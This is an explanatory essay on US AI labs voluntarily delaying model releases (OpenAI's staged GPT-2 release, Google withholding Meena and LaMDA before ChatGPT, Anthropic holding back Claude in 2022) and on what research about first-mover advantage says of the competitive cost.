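# Voluntary release restraint by US AI labs and its competitive consequences

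## What holding back a model means and how its cost can be measured

Release restraint is a developer's voluntary decision to delay, limit or cancel the release of an AI model that it could have offered. The American developers OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all done this since 2019, usually citing safety. Most of the models were frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The subject is now political because of the claim that the American lead over China in AI is so small that a few weeks of additional testing could erase it. The closest thing to evidence on this claim comes from cases in which companies held models back, sometimes for weeks and sometimes for most of a year, while their competitors carried on.

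### From training to release

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers first pre-train the model on large amounts of text, a long and expensive process in which software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts well. The pre-trained model can continue a passage fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then teach it to do so through post-training. People write example answers, rate the model's attempts or set it problems with checkable solutions, and further training pushes the model towards the better responses.

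Testing overlaps with post-training. Staff and outside evaluators measure what the model can do, try to get dangerous help from it and check whether it keeps refusing. The developer may add safeguards, such as a misuse classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers. It often publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer then prepares for launch by securing enough chips to serve customers, setting a price and building an interface.

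People who say a model "was finished" in a certain month may mean the end of any of these stages. The stage they choose changes the length of the window, which is the time between the date a model could have been released and the date it, or its replacement, was released. Suppose a model's pre-training ends in January, post-training yields a usable assistant in April, safety tests end in May, and the model goes on sale in August. Counting from January gives a window of seven months. But the company had nothing to sell before April, so the window is actually four months, one of which was spent on tests. If post-training continued through the summer, the August model is also better than the April one would have been, so the company gained something from the delay.

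### Forms of restraint

The simplest form is delay, in which the company waits and then releases the model to everyone. In a staged release, the company releases the model in steps, by size, feature or group of users, with time to observe between steps. Restricted access means offering the model only to approved organisations or people, perhaps indefinitely. Cancellation means the company never releases the model, and the window runs until a successor comes out.

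Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed such choices on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Solaiman noted that the stages of a staged release have no standard length and that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Staging can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI opened a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, the file of trained parameters that lets anyone run a model. The weights leaked 12 days later. Developers cannot recall weights once others have copied them, so each step is riskier for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the alternative, which researchers call structured access, in which the developer keeps the model behind an interface where it can enforce rules, monitor use and withdraw permission.

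*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access to a model, because auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. In the cases since 2019, the developer has mostly made that choice itself.

### What waiting costs and what it brings

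*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, argues that responsible development, including a willingness to delay release, takes money and time. A company can also lose revenue and the advantages of being first, such as early access to hardware, data and research talent if these become scarce.

When a company that sells a chatbot or coding tool holds back a model, users may form habits with a competitor's product. The competitor then gets their conversations, which help a developer find where its model fails. Researchers who want to see their work in use may leave for a company that releases its models. Outside programmers write their software around whichever interface is available, and that interface can become the standard.

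Askell and colleagues also listed benefits to the developer, including reputation, fewer lawsuits and less burdensome regulation. These benefits depend on customers being able to tell a safe product from an unsafe one, and they doubted that buyers of complex AI systems could. A delay can also give defenders time. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes how Project Glasswing gave selected firms early access to an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws, before other firms and researchers had anything comparable. That benefit goes only to the selected firms. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models open-weight release decisions, notes that a restriction may delay attackers, defenders whom the developer left out, or both. A restriction does not delay a well-funded attacker that has its own substitute for the model.

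How long any commercial loss lasts depends on the kind of race. Askell and colleagues distinguished a race to a definite endpoint, where losing a month could decide the outcome, from a perpetual race to stay ahead, where labs get another chance to lead with the next generation of models. In 2019 they considered the case for an endpoint speculative. They also said that a first-mover advantage in AI might not exist, and presented their analysis as a pessimistic scenario that assumes at least a moderate one.

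### Three tests

A list of possible costs does not establish that a particular delay incurred any of them. Three tests help to sort the cases.

How much a company gives up by holding back a model depends partly on whether the model was ready to sell. A company that withholds a prototype gives up much less than one that withholds a product, and sometimes it gives up only publicity.

Another test is whether the company held the model back for safety. Safety is a flattering explanation for a delay that may have had other causes, such as too few chips to serve the demand, disappointing quality, an existing business to protect, or fear of distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The company's word is therefore only weak evidence. It counts for more if the company gave the reason at the time, did safety work during the delay, and released the model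 when that work was done rather than when new servers arrived. A company can also have several motives at once, so a case can pass this test in part.

The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened if the developer had released the model without delay, including whether a rival did something during the delay that it would not otherwise have done. A competitor's launch in those weeks does not settle this, since the competitor may have planned it for a year. Better evidence would be a launch that a rival brought forward, customers who switched because the delayed model was unavailable, or a project that somebody started to fill the gap.

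*First-Mover Advantages Versus First-Mover Benefits* (Cirik and Makadok, 2023) describes the economic version of the problem. It defines a first-mover *advantage* as the difference between the first mover's performance and the follower's, and a first-mover *benefit* as the difference between the first mover's performance and what the same firm would have achieved as a follower. The benefit isolates the effect of timing but usually can't be observed, while the observable advantage also includes the effects of every other difference between the two firms.

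The cost of holding back a model is the developer's result if it releases at once minus its result if it waits. Once the developer has waited, only the second result can be observed. People tend to substitute a rival's result for the first, which counts the effects of the rival's better engineers, larger sales force or cheaper chips as part of the cost of the delay.

### What research on first movers found

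The belief that being first to market is very valuable has a long history in business schools, and for a while the data seemed to support it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?* cites old figures from a large survey database of businesses, in which market pioneers had a mean market share of about 30 percent, compared with 19 percent for early followers and 13 percent for late entrants.

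*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) identifies three sources of advantage for a pioneer. It may keep a technological lead through patents or accumulated experience, it may acquire scarce assets before others can, and its customers may find it difficult or expensive to switch. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. They also described advantages for followers, which can free-ride on the pioneer's spending and enter when technology and demand are less uncertain. A shift in technology can also give followers a chance to enter, and incumbents are often slow to adapt.

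The survey figures were seriously flawed because the databases covered only firms that still existed and relied on one employee per firm to say whether it had been a pioneer. Some 52 percent said yes. To correct these problems, *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) used articles and books written while each market was forming to identify the firm that sold first. In the 36 product categories with full data, 47 percent of pioneers had failed, meaning that sales under the original brand had ended. Pioneers' mean market share was 10 percent, and only 11 percent of them still led their markets. In the categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years.

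The firms that did well were what Golder and Tellis called early leaders, which had the largest share once a market began to grow quickly. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in the post-war categories.

| | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Mean market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still leading the market | 11% | 53% |

These numbers are disputed, partly because the identity of the pioneer depends on how the market is defined. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery (2012) objected that Golder and Tellis had counted Xerox as a late entrant in copiers when it was the pioneer in plain-paper copiers. Other research on survival found no effect of entry order, or a positive one. Market share also doesn't measure profit, and one study that Lieberman and Montgomery reviewed found that pioneers were more profitable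 for 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. In their reading, early entrants often gain market share, but the gain tends to decay, and nobody should believe in a first-mover advantage without a plausible mechanism for the case at hand. Lieberman later told UCLA Anderson Review more bluntly, in *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, that "on balance, first-movers don't do well".

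Lieberman and Montgomery reported that followers overtake pioneers most easily where products improve fast and customers largely agree on which product is better, which describes the market for AI models rather well. They also distinguished new kinds of products from new generations of existing ones, and most frontier models are new generations. A study of European mobile phone operators, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived. On this evidence, releasing a new model generation late should put a developer at a disadvantage for a while. Entering a new category late, as with general-purpose chatbots after ChatGPT's launch, could do more harm.

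The research does not measure the effect of a six-week delay, however. It measures time in years, and many of the markets it covers are for products such as detergent and cameras. It is most useful here as a check on claims that a delay lost the lead. Anyone who makes such a claim should be able to say whether the lead was lost through technology, scarce assets, switching costs or network effects.

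### GPT-2, 2019

The first well-known case is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI, then a small San Francisco laboratory, announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the full model, the training code or the dataset because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Its examples were fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. It published a much smaller version instead, and by May it was calling its approach a staged release. The parameter counts below are the corrected ones; OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

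| Parameters | Released in 2019 | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | A technical paper |
| 355 million | May | Sample outputs from all four sizes; the two larger models for selected partners |
| 774 million | August | A report on social impacts and a template agreement for sharing models |
| 1.5 billion | November | An updated report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

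Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the last step to 5 November, which makes the window just under nine months.

GPT-2 was a research result with some commercial promise rather than a product ready to sell. OpenAI had finished pre-training it but had not done the post-training that would have made it an assistant. OpenAI reported that it took a few tries to get a good sample. About half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but the model could do poorly on technical ones, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Programmers still found uses for it as a component of tools such as code completion and writing aids.

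The record mostly suggests that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 as a precaution. It used the time to sign agreements with four research institutions that studied misuse, detection and bias. Chips and quality do not explain the delay, since publishing a file does not require many servers and the company already had all four sizes of the model in February. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that some researchers had thought the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. It could have been both. The publicity also had a drawback, as OpenAI later attributed the online chatter about misusing GPT-2 to media coverage of its announcement. By the autumn, the protective reason for waiting had weakened too. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete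 staged release.

The counterfactual test gives an unusually clear result here because others released a comparable model and explained why. In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including the weights. They and their colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they had done the work because OpenAI had not released its largest model. The students had no earlier experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Google supplied the cloud computing for the training run, worth about $50,000, through a research programme. On most of the standard datasets, their model predicted text about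 as well as OpenAI's. They argued that release would help defenders, since large language models were the best available tool for spotting machine-written text.

In its February announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its work and claimed only that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

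Some of these groups followed OpenAI's example. The makers of Grover at first held back their larger versions, the company Hugging Face decided not to release some of its internal models, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he would release his own replica on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He withheld it after talking with researchers. The delay therefore led some groups to release models and others to withhold them, but nobody took a market from OpenAI.

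It is much less clear whether the delay prevented harm. OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), sorted potential abusers into low-skilled individuals, moderately skilled programmers and well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers. Monitoring of public forums found no direct misuse of GPT-2 and no clear sharing of malicious code. It did find talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, and a small number of explicit plans. The monitoring could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals.

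A partner institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI treated the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model.

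The absence of visible misuse could mean that caution worked or that the danger was never great. The second explanation seems more likely for the largest GPT-2 model, because the Brown replica had been available to anyone since August and OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse in November. Reflecting on the GPT-2 decision five years later, Jack Clark, who had worked on it at OpenAI, said that justifying present policy by imagined future risks was "a big problem" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

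OpenAI had almost no revenue to lose by waiting. If it had released GPT-2 in full in February, it would have given the model away, as it did in November. Its agreements with research partners were expressly non-commercial. Deep TabNine, a code-completion program that was one of the better-known tools built on GPT-2 that year, was the work of a former OpenAI intern. It appeared in July, while OpenAI was still holding back the two largest models.

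## Google keeps LaMDA from the public, 2021 to 2023

Google had much more to lose by waiting than OpenAI did with GPT-2. By 2020 its researchers had built a chatbot that could talk about almost anything. For three years the company largely withheld that chatbot and its successor from the public, citing safety and answer quality. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and took the lead in a market that Google had long said was the future of search.

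### Meena and LaMDA

Google described the earlier chatbot, Meena, in January 2020. It had 2.6 billion parameters, 1.7 times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 8.5 times as much data, drawn from public conversations on social media. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) reports how paid raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second question was necessary because a program that only replies "I don't know" to questions and "ok" to statements makes sense 70 percent of the time. Meena averaged 79 percent across the two scores, compared with 86 percent for people and 56 percent for the best of the other chatbots tested.

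In Google's announcement of Meena, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (2020), Adiwardana and Luong explained that the company was not offering a public demonstration because of problems with safety and bias. They added that Google might share the trained model in the coming months to help other researchers, but it never did.

LaMDA, short for Language Models for Dialog Applications, followed in May 2021. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) reported in *LaMDA* that pre-training the model on 1.56 trillion words took about 58 days on 1,024 of Google's own chips. Post-training took only 36 hours on 64 chips, although paid workers first had to hold and rate thousands of conversations.

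Some of those workers tried to provoke LaMDA into breaking a list of safety rules, and others marked the replies that broke them. The researchers then trained the model to predict these marks. For each user message, LaMDA generated several replies, filtered out those with a poor predicted safety score and ranked the rest by predicted quality. Making sense counted three times as much in the ranking as being specific or being interesting each did.

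The researchers also trained LaMDA to check its drafts with a search engine, a calculator and a translator. In one example, the first draft included a claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, which is implausible because she first exhibited after his career was over. The model ran two searches, found no support for the claim and replaced it with a correct remark about her background in Japanese flower arrangement.

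| Measure | What it counts | Pre-training only | With post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | Replies that make sense in context | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specificity | Replies that fit this conversation in particular | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interestingness | Replies that are witty, insightful or likely to catch attention | 15.8% | 25.7% |
| Safety | Replies that break none of the safety rules | 88.0% | 95.2% |
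| Groundedness | Replies with factual claims that known sources support, as a share of all replies with such claims | 57.9% | 73.2% |

LaMDA scored close to the paid workers who wrote replies for comparison on sensibleness and specificity, and higher on interestingness. Thoppilan and colleagues warned that this was a weak standard because the workers had little training and no particular incentive to be interesting. They also described the model as "still far from the crowdworkers' performance" on safety and groundedness.

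The remaining errors were serious for a company that sells reliable answers. About one reply in 20 broke a safety rule, although the score came from deliberately provocative conversations, and ordinary users would have seen fewer bad replies than the table suggests. More than a quarter of replies with factual claims lacked support. In one conversation, LaMDA correctly stated that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, but two replies later it said he had brought back moon rocks. The researchers also noted that most of their testers found common problems and missed rare ones, which matter more once millions of people use a system. They called their work a recipe for eventually producing versions fit for use, and said this was not the final one.

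LaMDA was therefore much closer to a product than GPT-2 had been, but it was not finished. Google let outsiders try it in August 2022 through an app, AI Test Kitchen. According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, the app limited people to structured scenarios instead of open-ended conversation. In one scenario, LaMDA would talk only about dogs. The model was already famous by then because a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had claimed in June that it was sentient, which most experts dismissed.

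### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, with little publicity. It had no internet access, had no information about events after 2021 and often gave confidently worded wrong answers. Even so, it gained a million registered users in five days. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and by its first anniversary it had more than 100 million weekly users, according to *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026).

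ChatGPT's main technical advantage was its post-training. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. LaMDA's published method relied more on filtering and ranking responses after the model had generated them.

### The reasons Google gave

At a company-wide meeting in mid-December, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, then the head of AI, answered that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, which drew on a CNBC report. Dean was worried about bias, toxicity and invented facts, especially in anything related to search. Google already used the technology behind LaMDA in ways users did not see, such as recognising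 searches by people who might need personal help. Dean said the company wanted to put it into more visible products, but that "it's super important we get this right".

Pichai gave a fuller account on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026. He said that Google had already conceived of the product that became ChatGPT, and that it was LaMDA. But he said Google had no complete version trained with human feedback, and the version he had seen was "a lot more toxic", so Google could not possibly have released it then. He also thought that years of measuring search quality had given Google a higher bar for releases than other companies had. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) presented this as a decision to put safety before speed.

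In the interview, however, Pichai said that Google had been working out how to release LaMDA, which describes an unfinished project as much as a decision to hold one back. He also suggested that Google had missed a signal from the use of OpenAI's models for programming through GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, where the jump in ability from one generation to the next may have been easier to see than in ordinary conversation.

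Google's chief executive, explaining the company's defeat three years later, had obvious reasons to call it prudence, but the older record partly supports him. Google cited safety when it announced Meena, almost three years before ChatGPT existed, and its researchers did substantial safety work in the meantime. The timing of the release fits the safety explanation less well. Google released its chatbot when a competitor forced it to, and nobody at the company announced that the problems with toxicity and invented facts had been solved.

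"Reputational risk" is also an ambiguous reason. The same answer often both harms a user and embarrasses Google, but a company that cares mainly about embarrassment will accept more risk once a competitor has made errors seem normal. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* predicted this in December 2022, saying that ChatGPT would draw criticism that would otherwise have fallen on Google and would teach people to treat chatbots with scepticism.

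### Other explanations

Of the other explanations for why Google held LaMDA back, the best supported is that its answers were unreliable, which overlaps with the safety explanation. When Google built a public chatbot on LaMDA, users generally found it weaker than ChatGPT, and by May 2023 the company had moved it to a newer model, PaLM 2. TheWrap's description of LaMDA as more capable than ChatGPT now looks wrong, as does Lemoine's claim to TheWrap that LaMDA "would smoke ChatGPT" if Google ever released it.

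Cost probably mattered too, though more for search than for a separate chatbot. A language model performs a large calculation for every word fragment it produces, while a search engine mostly looks things up in a prebuilt index. In February 2023 Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard keyword search. Google handled several billion searches a day, so using a language model for all of them would have been very expensive. When the company announced its chatbot that month, it chose a smaller version of LaMDA that needed less computing power, so that more people could use it. But AI Test Kitchen limited what people could talk about, which suggests that Google was also worried about what LaMDA would say. If cost had been its only concern, it could have opened a chatbot to a limited number of users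 in 2021 and let them talk about anything.

The threat to advertising is harder to assess. Google earns money when people click on advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers the question directly leaves less room for them. TheWrap quoted Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who called this a case of the innovator's dilemma, the tendency of successful firms to neglect a new technology that would undercut their existing business. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, instead said that Google thought a lot about how something could damage its reputation.

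No public document shows executives rejecting a LaMDA release to protect advertising. They would have had little reason to mention such a motive at a staff meeting, so its absence from their answers doesn't show whether they had it. The motive would also have worked indirectly, because a company that expects to earn less from a new product has less reason to move quickly on the work that would make it safe. LaMDA went a long time without the human-feedback training that Pichai later said it lacked.

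The speed of Google's response to ChatGPT suggests that the company had lacked urgency before. It announced its chatbot 68 days after ChatGPT's launch and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain after 111 days. If Google had made the same effort when it published the LaMDA paper in January 2022, it might have had a public chatbot by about May of that year, about ten months earlier than it did. This is a rough estimate, and the difference could have been smaller, since Google's researchers learned a good deal during 2022, some of it from ChatGPT.

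### Bard

ChatGPT's success reportedly led Google's management to declare a "code red", and Pichai reassigned teams to respond. On 6 February 2023, after Google had kept its chatbots in-house for three years, he announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* that Bard would go first to "trusted testers" and then to the public within weeks.

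Pichai said Bard could, for example, explain discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to a child. In a promotional animation of this, Bard credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A European telescope in Chile had taken the first such picture in 2004. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8 percent that day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion.

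That sum is a poor measure of what waiting cost Google. Microsoft had shown a version of its search engine Bing with a built-in OpenAI model the day before, and investors may have been reacting to that as much as to the advertisement's mistake about astronomy. The shares had also recovered by May. The episode does illustrate the risk of hurrying, since Google could have checked the advertisement in a few minutes.

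The executives' warnings about invented facts also proved accurate. In April 2023, the CBS News broadcast *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* described how James Manyika, a senior Google executive, had asked Bard about inflation. Bard wrote an essay and recommended five books that did not exist. By then, Google had made Bard public despite such errors.

### The people who left

Two of LaMDA's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. De Freitas had led the work on Meena, and Shazeer was a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. The Wall Street Journal later reported that both had pressed Google to let the public use their chatbot and that executives had refused. Character.AI opened to the public in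 September 2022, some months before Bard. Shazeer said afterwards that large companies faced too much brand risk to launch anything fun.

In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring back Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their colleagues. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, the family of models that had replaced LaMDA and PaLM. Google had by then also renamed Bard as Gemini.

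The departure of Shazeer and De Freitas is the loss most clearly linked to Google's decision to hold LaMDA back. They wanted to release the model, the company would not let them, and they left and released something similar. But the $2.7 billion Google later paid overstates the loss, because much of the money went to Character.AI's investors and employees, and Google got a licence as well as staff. Shazeer might also have left anyway, as several of his co-authors on the transformer paper did to start companies. CBS News reported that some employees quit for the opposite reason, because they thought Google was moving too fast. Alphabet could easily afford the sum, which its search business took in about every four days in the third quarter of 2026.

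### Would an earlier release have changed the outcome?

An earlier release of LaMDA would probably not have prevented ChatGPT, because OpenAI did not launch it to fill a gap left by Google. It might have made Google the company people associated with chatbots, but the experience of other companies suggests that this was far from certain. Meta released its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to the American public in August 2022, but it attracted some mockery and few lasting users. That November, Meta also released Galactica, a model for scientific text, and withdrew the public demo after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. Gizmodo recalled an older failure, Microsoft's Tay, which Twitter users had turned into a source of racist abuse within 24 hours of its launch in 2016.

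Meta released a chatbot before OpenAI did and gained no advantage from being earlier. ChatGPT was what Golder and Tellis called an early leader, rather than the pioneer in its category. To win that position, Google would have needed a chatbot better than the January 2022 version of LaMDA by the end of November 2022. Restraint therefore lost Google at most a good chance of leading, and another American company took the lead instead.

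### Google's recovery

Google remained behind for longer than the ten-month window. On Cheeky Pint, Pichai acknowledged that its language models had trailed the best ones. He thought outsiders had probably noticed the change with Gemini 2.5, which came out in March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT's launch. The late release can't explain all of this delay. Pichai said Google had also accepted a higher initial cost by designing Gemini from the start to handle images and sound as well as text. Google was competing for first place by the autumn of 2026, when it released its Gemini 4 models.

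Google's and OpenAI's own figures show that Google's chatbot has recovered more slowly than its models. Google reports monthly users of the Gemini app and OpenAI reports weekly users of ChatGPT, so the columns below overstate Gemini's use relative to ChatGPT's.

| | ChatGPT, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2024 | 200 million | 90 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 650 million |
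| February 2026 | 900 million | 750 million |
| October to December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1 billion |

The Gemini figures for 2024 and 2025 come from 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025), and the February 2026 figure comes from The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building*. The latest Gemini figure comes from Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The earlier ChatGPT figures come from 문, and the latest comes from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which also reports more than 100 million paying users.

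Google gained most of its ground on ChatGPT between late 2024 and October 2025, when Gemini's user numbers rose about sevenfold and ChatGPT's fourfold. Both have since grown by about half, so the relative gap has hardly narrowed. ChatGPT's growth slowed in early 2026, which 문 attributed to competition from Google and Anthropic, but then picked up again. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports 200 million new users in two months. Four years after its launch, ChatGPT is still the most popular chatbot, even though Google can promote Gemini through its search engine and Android.

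OpenAI's technical lead over Google disappeared within one or two generations of models, but its users' habits lasted longer, which is roughly what research on first movers would predict. It is unclear how many of those users Google could have won by releasing LaMDA sooner.

Search advertising, the business that Google was supposedly protecting, has done well. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's revenue from "Search and other" was $63.35 billion, 12 percent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). In the same quarter of 2022, the last before ChatGPT, it was about $39.5 billion. Pichai said that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years and credited AI features for the growth. The fear that conversational answers would ruin search advertising has not come true so far, although Google had more than three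 years to fit advertisements around them.

Google's search business shows some signs of pressure. Search revenue had grown by 17 percent in the second quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reported that clicks on Google's advertisements rose by 8 percent in the third quarter, compared with 11 percent over the first nine months of the year. OpenAI has also taken some of the questions that people would once have typed into Google. In November 2026 it put ChatGPT's search volume at a fifth of Google's (Southern, 2026, *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*). OpenAI counted only questions that sent ChatGPT to the web, and it did not explain where its figure for Google came from. Even if the true share is half as large, it would be well above the roughly 3 percent of the search market that Microsoft's chief executive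 said Bing had won in more than a decade.

### An unexpected benefit in court

ChatGPT's success also helped Google in its antitrust case over search. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The Justice Department then asked him to force Google to sell Chrome and to ban the payments. During the case, Google argued that AI could disrupt its business and that ChatGPT might become a competitor, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), which relays a report in The Verge.

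Mehta largely accepted the argument when he decided on remedies in September 2025. He wrote that the emergence of generative AI had changed the course of the case, and that the new AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been for decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He refused to order the sale of Chrome and let Google keep paying for default placement, as long as the contracts were not exclusive. Alphabet's shares rose about 9 percent the next day, adding more than $200 billion to its value, over twice what it had lost on the day of the Bard error.

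Not all of that gain came from having strong AI competitors, and the rise of AI also counted against Google in the ruling. Mehta extended the ban on exclusive contracts to the Gemini app so that Google could not use the same tactics to dominate chatbots. He also ordered the company to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which may include AI developers. If Google had released LaMDA in 2022, it could still have cited some AI competition, since OpenAI was going to launch its own chatbot anyway. But if Google had come to dominate chatbots as it dominated search, it would have had a much harder time persuading a judge that the market was correcting itself.

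## Anthropic does not release Claude in 2022

Like Google, Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot when ChatGPT came out. Anthropic was a San Francisco start-up with about 50 employees, and its chatbot was called Claude. Seven former OpenAI employees had founded the company in 2021 because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough. One of them, Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, became chief executive. He has since said several times that Anthropic could have launched Claude before ChatGPT but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race between AI companies. The race began anyway, and several reports suggest that rumours about Claude helped to start it.

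### From training to launch

Anthropic disclosed the decision on 8 March 2023, in two sentences of a long statement of its beliefs, *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It had since begun to offer Claude to customers because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

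In the statement, Anthropic also explained why it would build a frontier model despite its worries about AI. It expected the most serious safety problems to appear only in very capable systems, and some of its safety methods did not work on small models. It acknowledged that such research might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but thought that a company far behind the frontier would learn too little. By training Claude and keeping it private, Anthropic could do the research without adding to public competition.

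According to Singh's retrospective *Anthropic* (2026), in the Indian magazine Open, the company had a working chatbot by the summer. Employees debated on Slack whether to release it. Some feared that a successful launch would push other labs to rush out their own chatbots with less testing, and Amodei was worried enough about this to wait.

Anthropic published a good deal of safety research in the meantime. In August it described almost 39,000 attempts by paid workers to provoke its models into harmful answers. In December it introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. In further training, a model judges which answers are less harmful, a task that earlier methods gave to people.

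A few outside companies also got access. By March 2023 the software company Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo had been testing Claude for months. Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Even then, Anthropic mainly offered the model to businesses, which had to request access. Consumers could use Claude through Poe, a Quora app that had opened to the public in February. Anthropic did not open its own chatbot website until July, and only in the United States and Britain.

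The window therefore lasted between six months and a year, depending on the starting date. Amodei puts it at roughly six months, which fits a start at the end of the summer, when the chatbot became usable, better than one in the spring, when the model was trained.

To be first and start the race, Anthropic would have had to release Claude before ChatGPT launched on 30 November. After that launch, Anthropic took another 104 days to open Claude to business customers, about as long as Google took to open Bard. Continued safety testing may explain some of Anthropic's delay, but the company was also small and had no partner like Microsoft to supply data centres for millions of users. It also lacked an app, but this was a smaller obstacle, since OpenAI put ChatGPT together in about two weeks.

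In the summer of 2022, Claude was probably closer to being a product than LaMDA was, because Anthropic was already training its models with human feedback. The model was usable, but Anthropic could not yet have served a mass market. No independent test of the summer version exists, so this assessment depends partly on what Anthropic has said about it.

### Amodei's accounts

Almost everything known about the motive also comes from Anthropic, mostly from Amodei. In 2024 TIME reported that the company had wanted to do more internal safety testing and feared setting off a dangerous race. Amodei told the magazine, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", a remark that Singh quotes.

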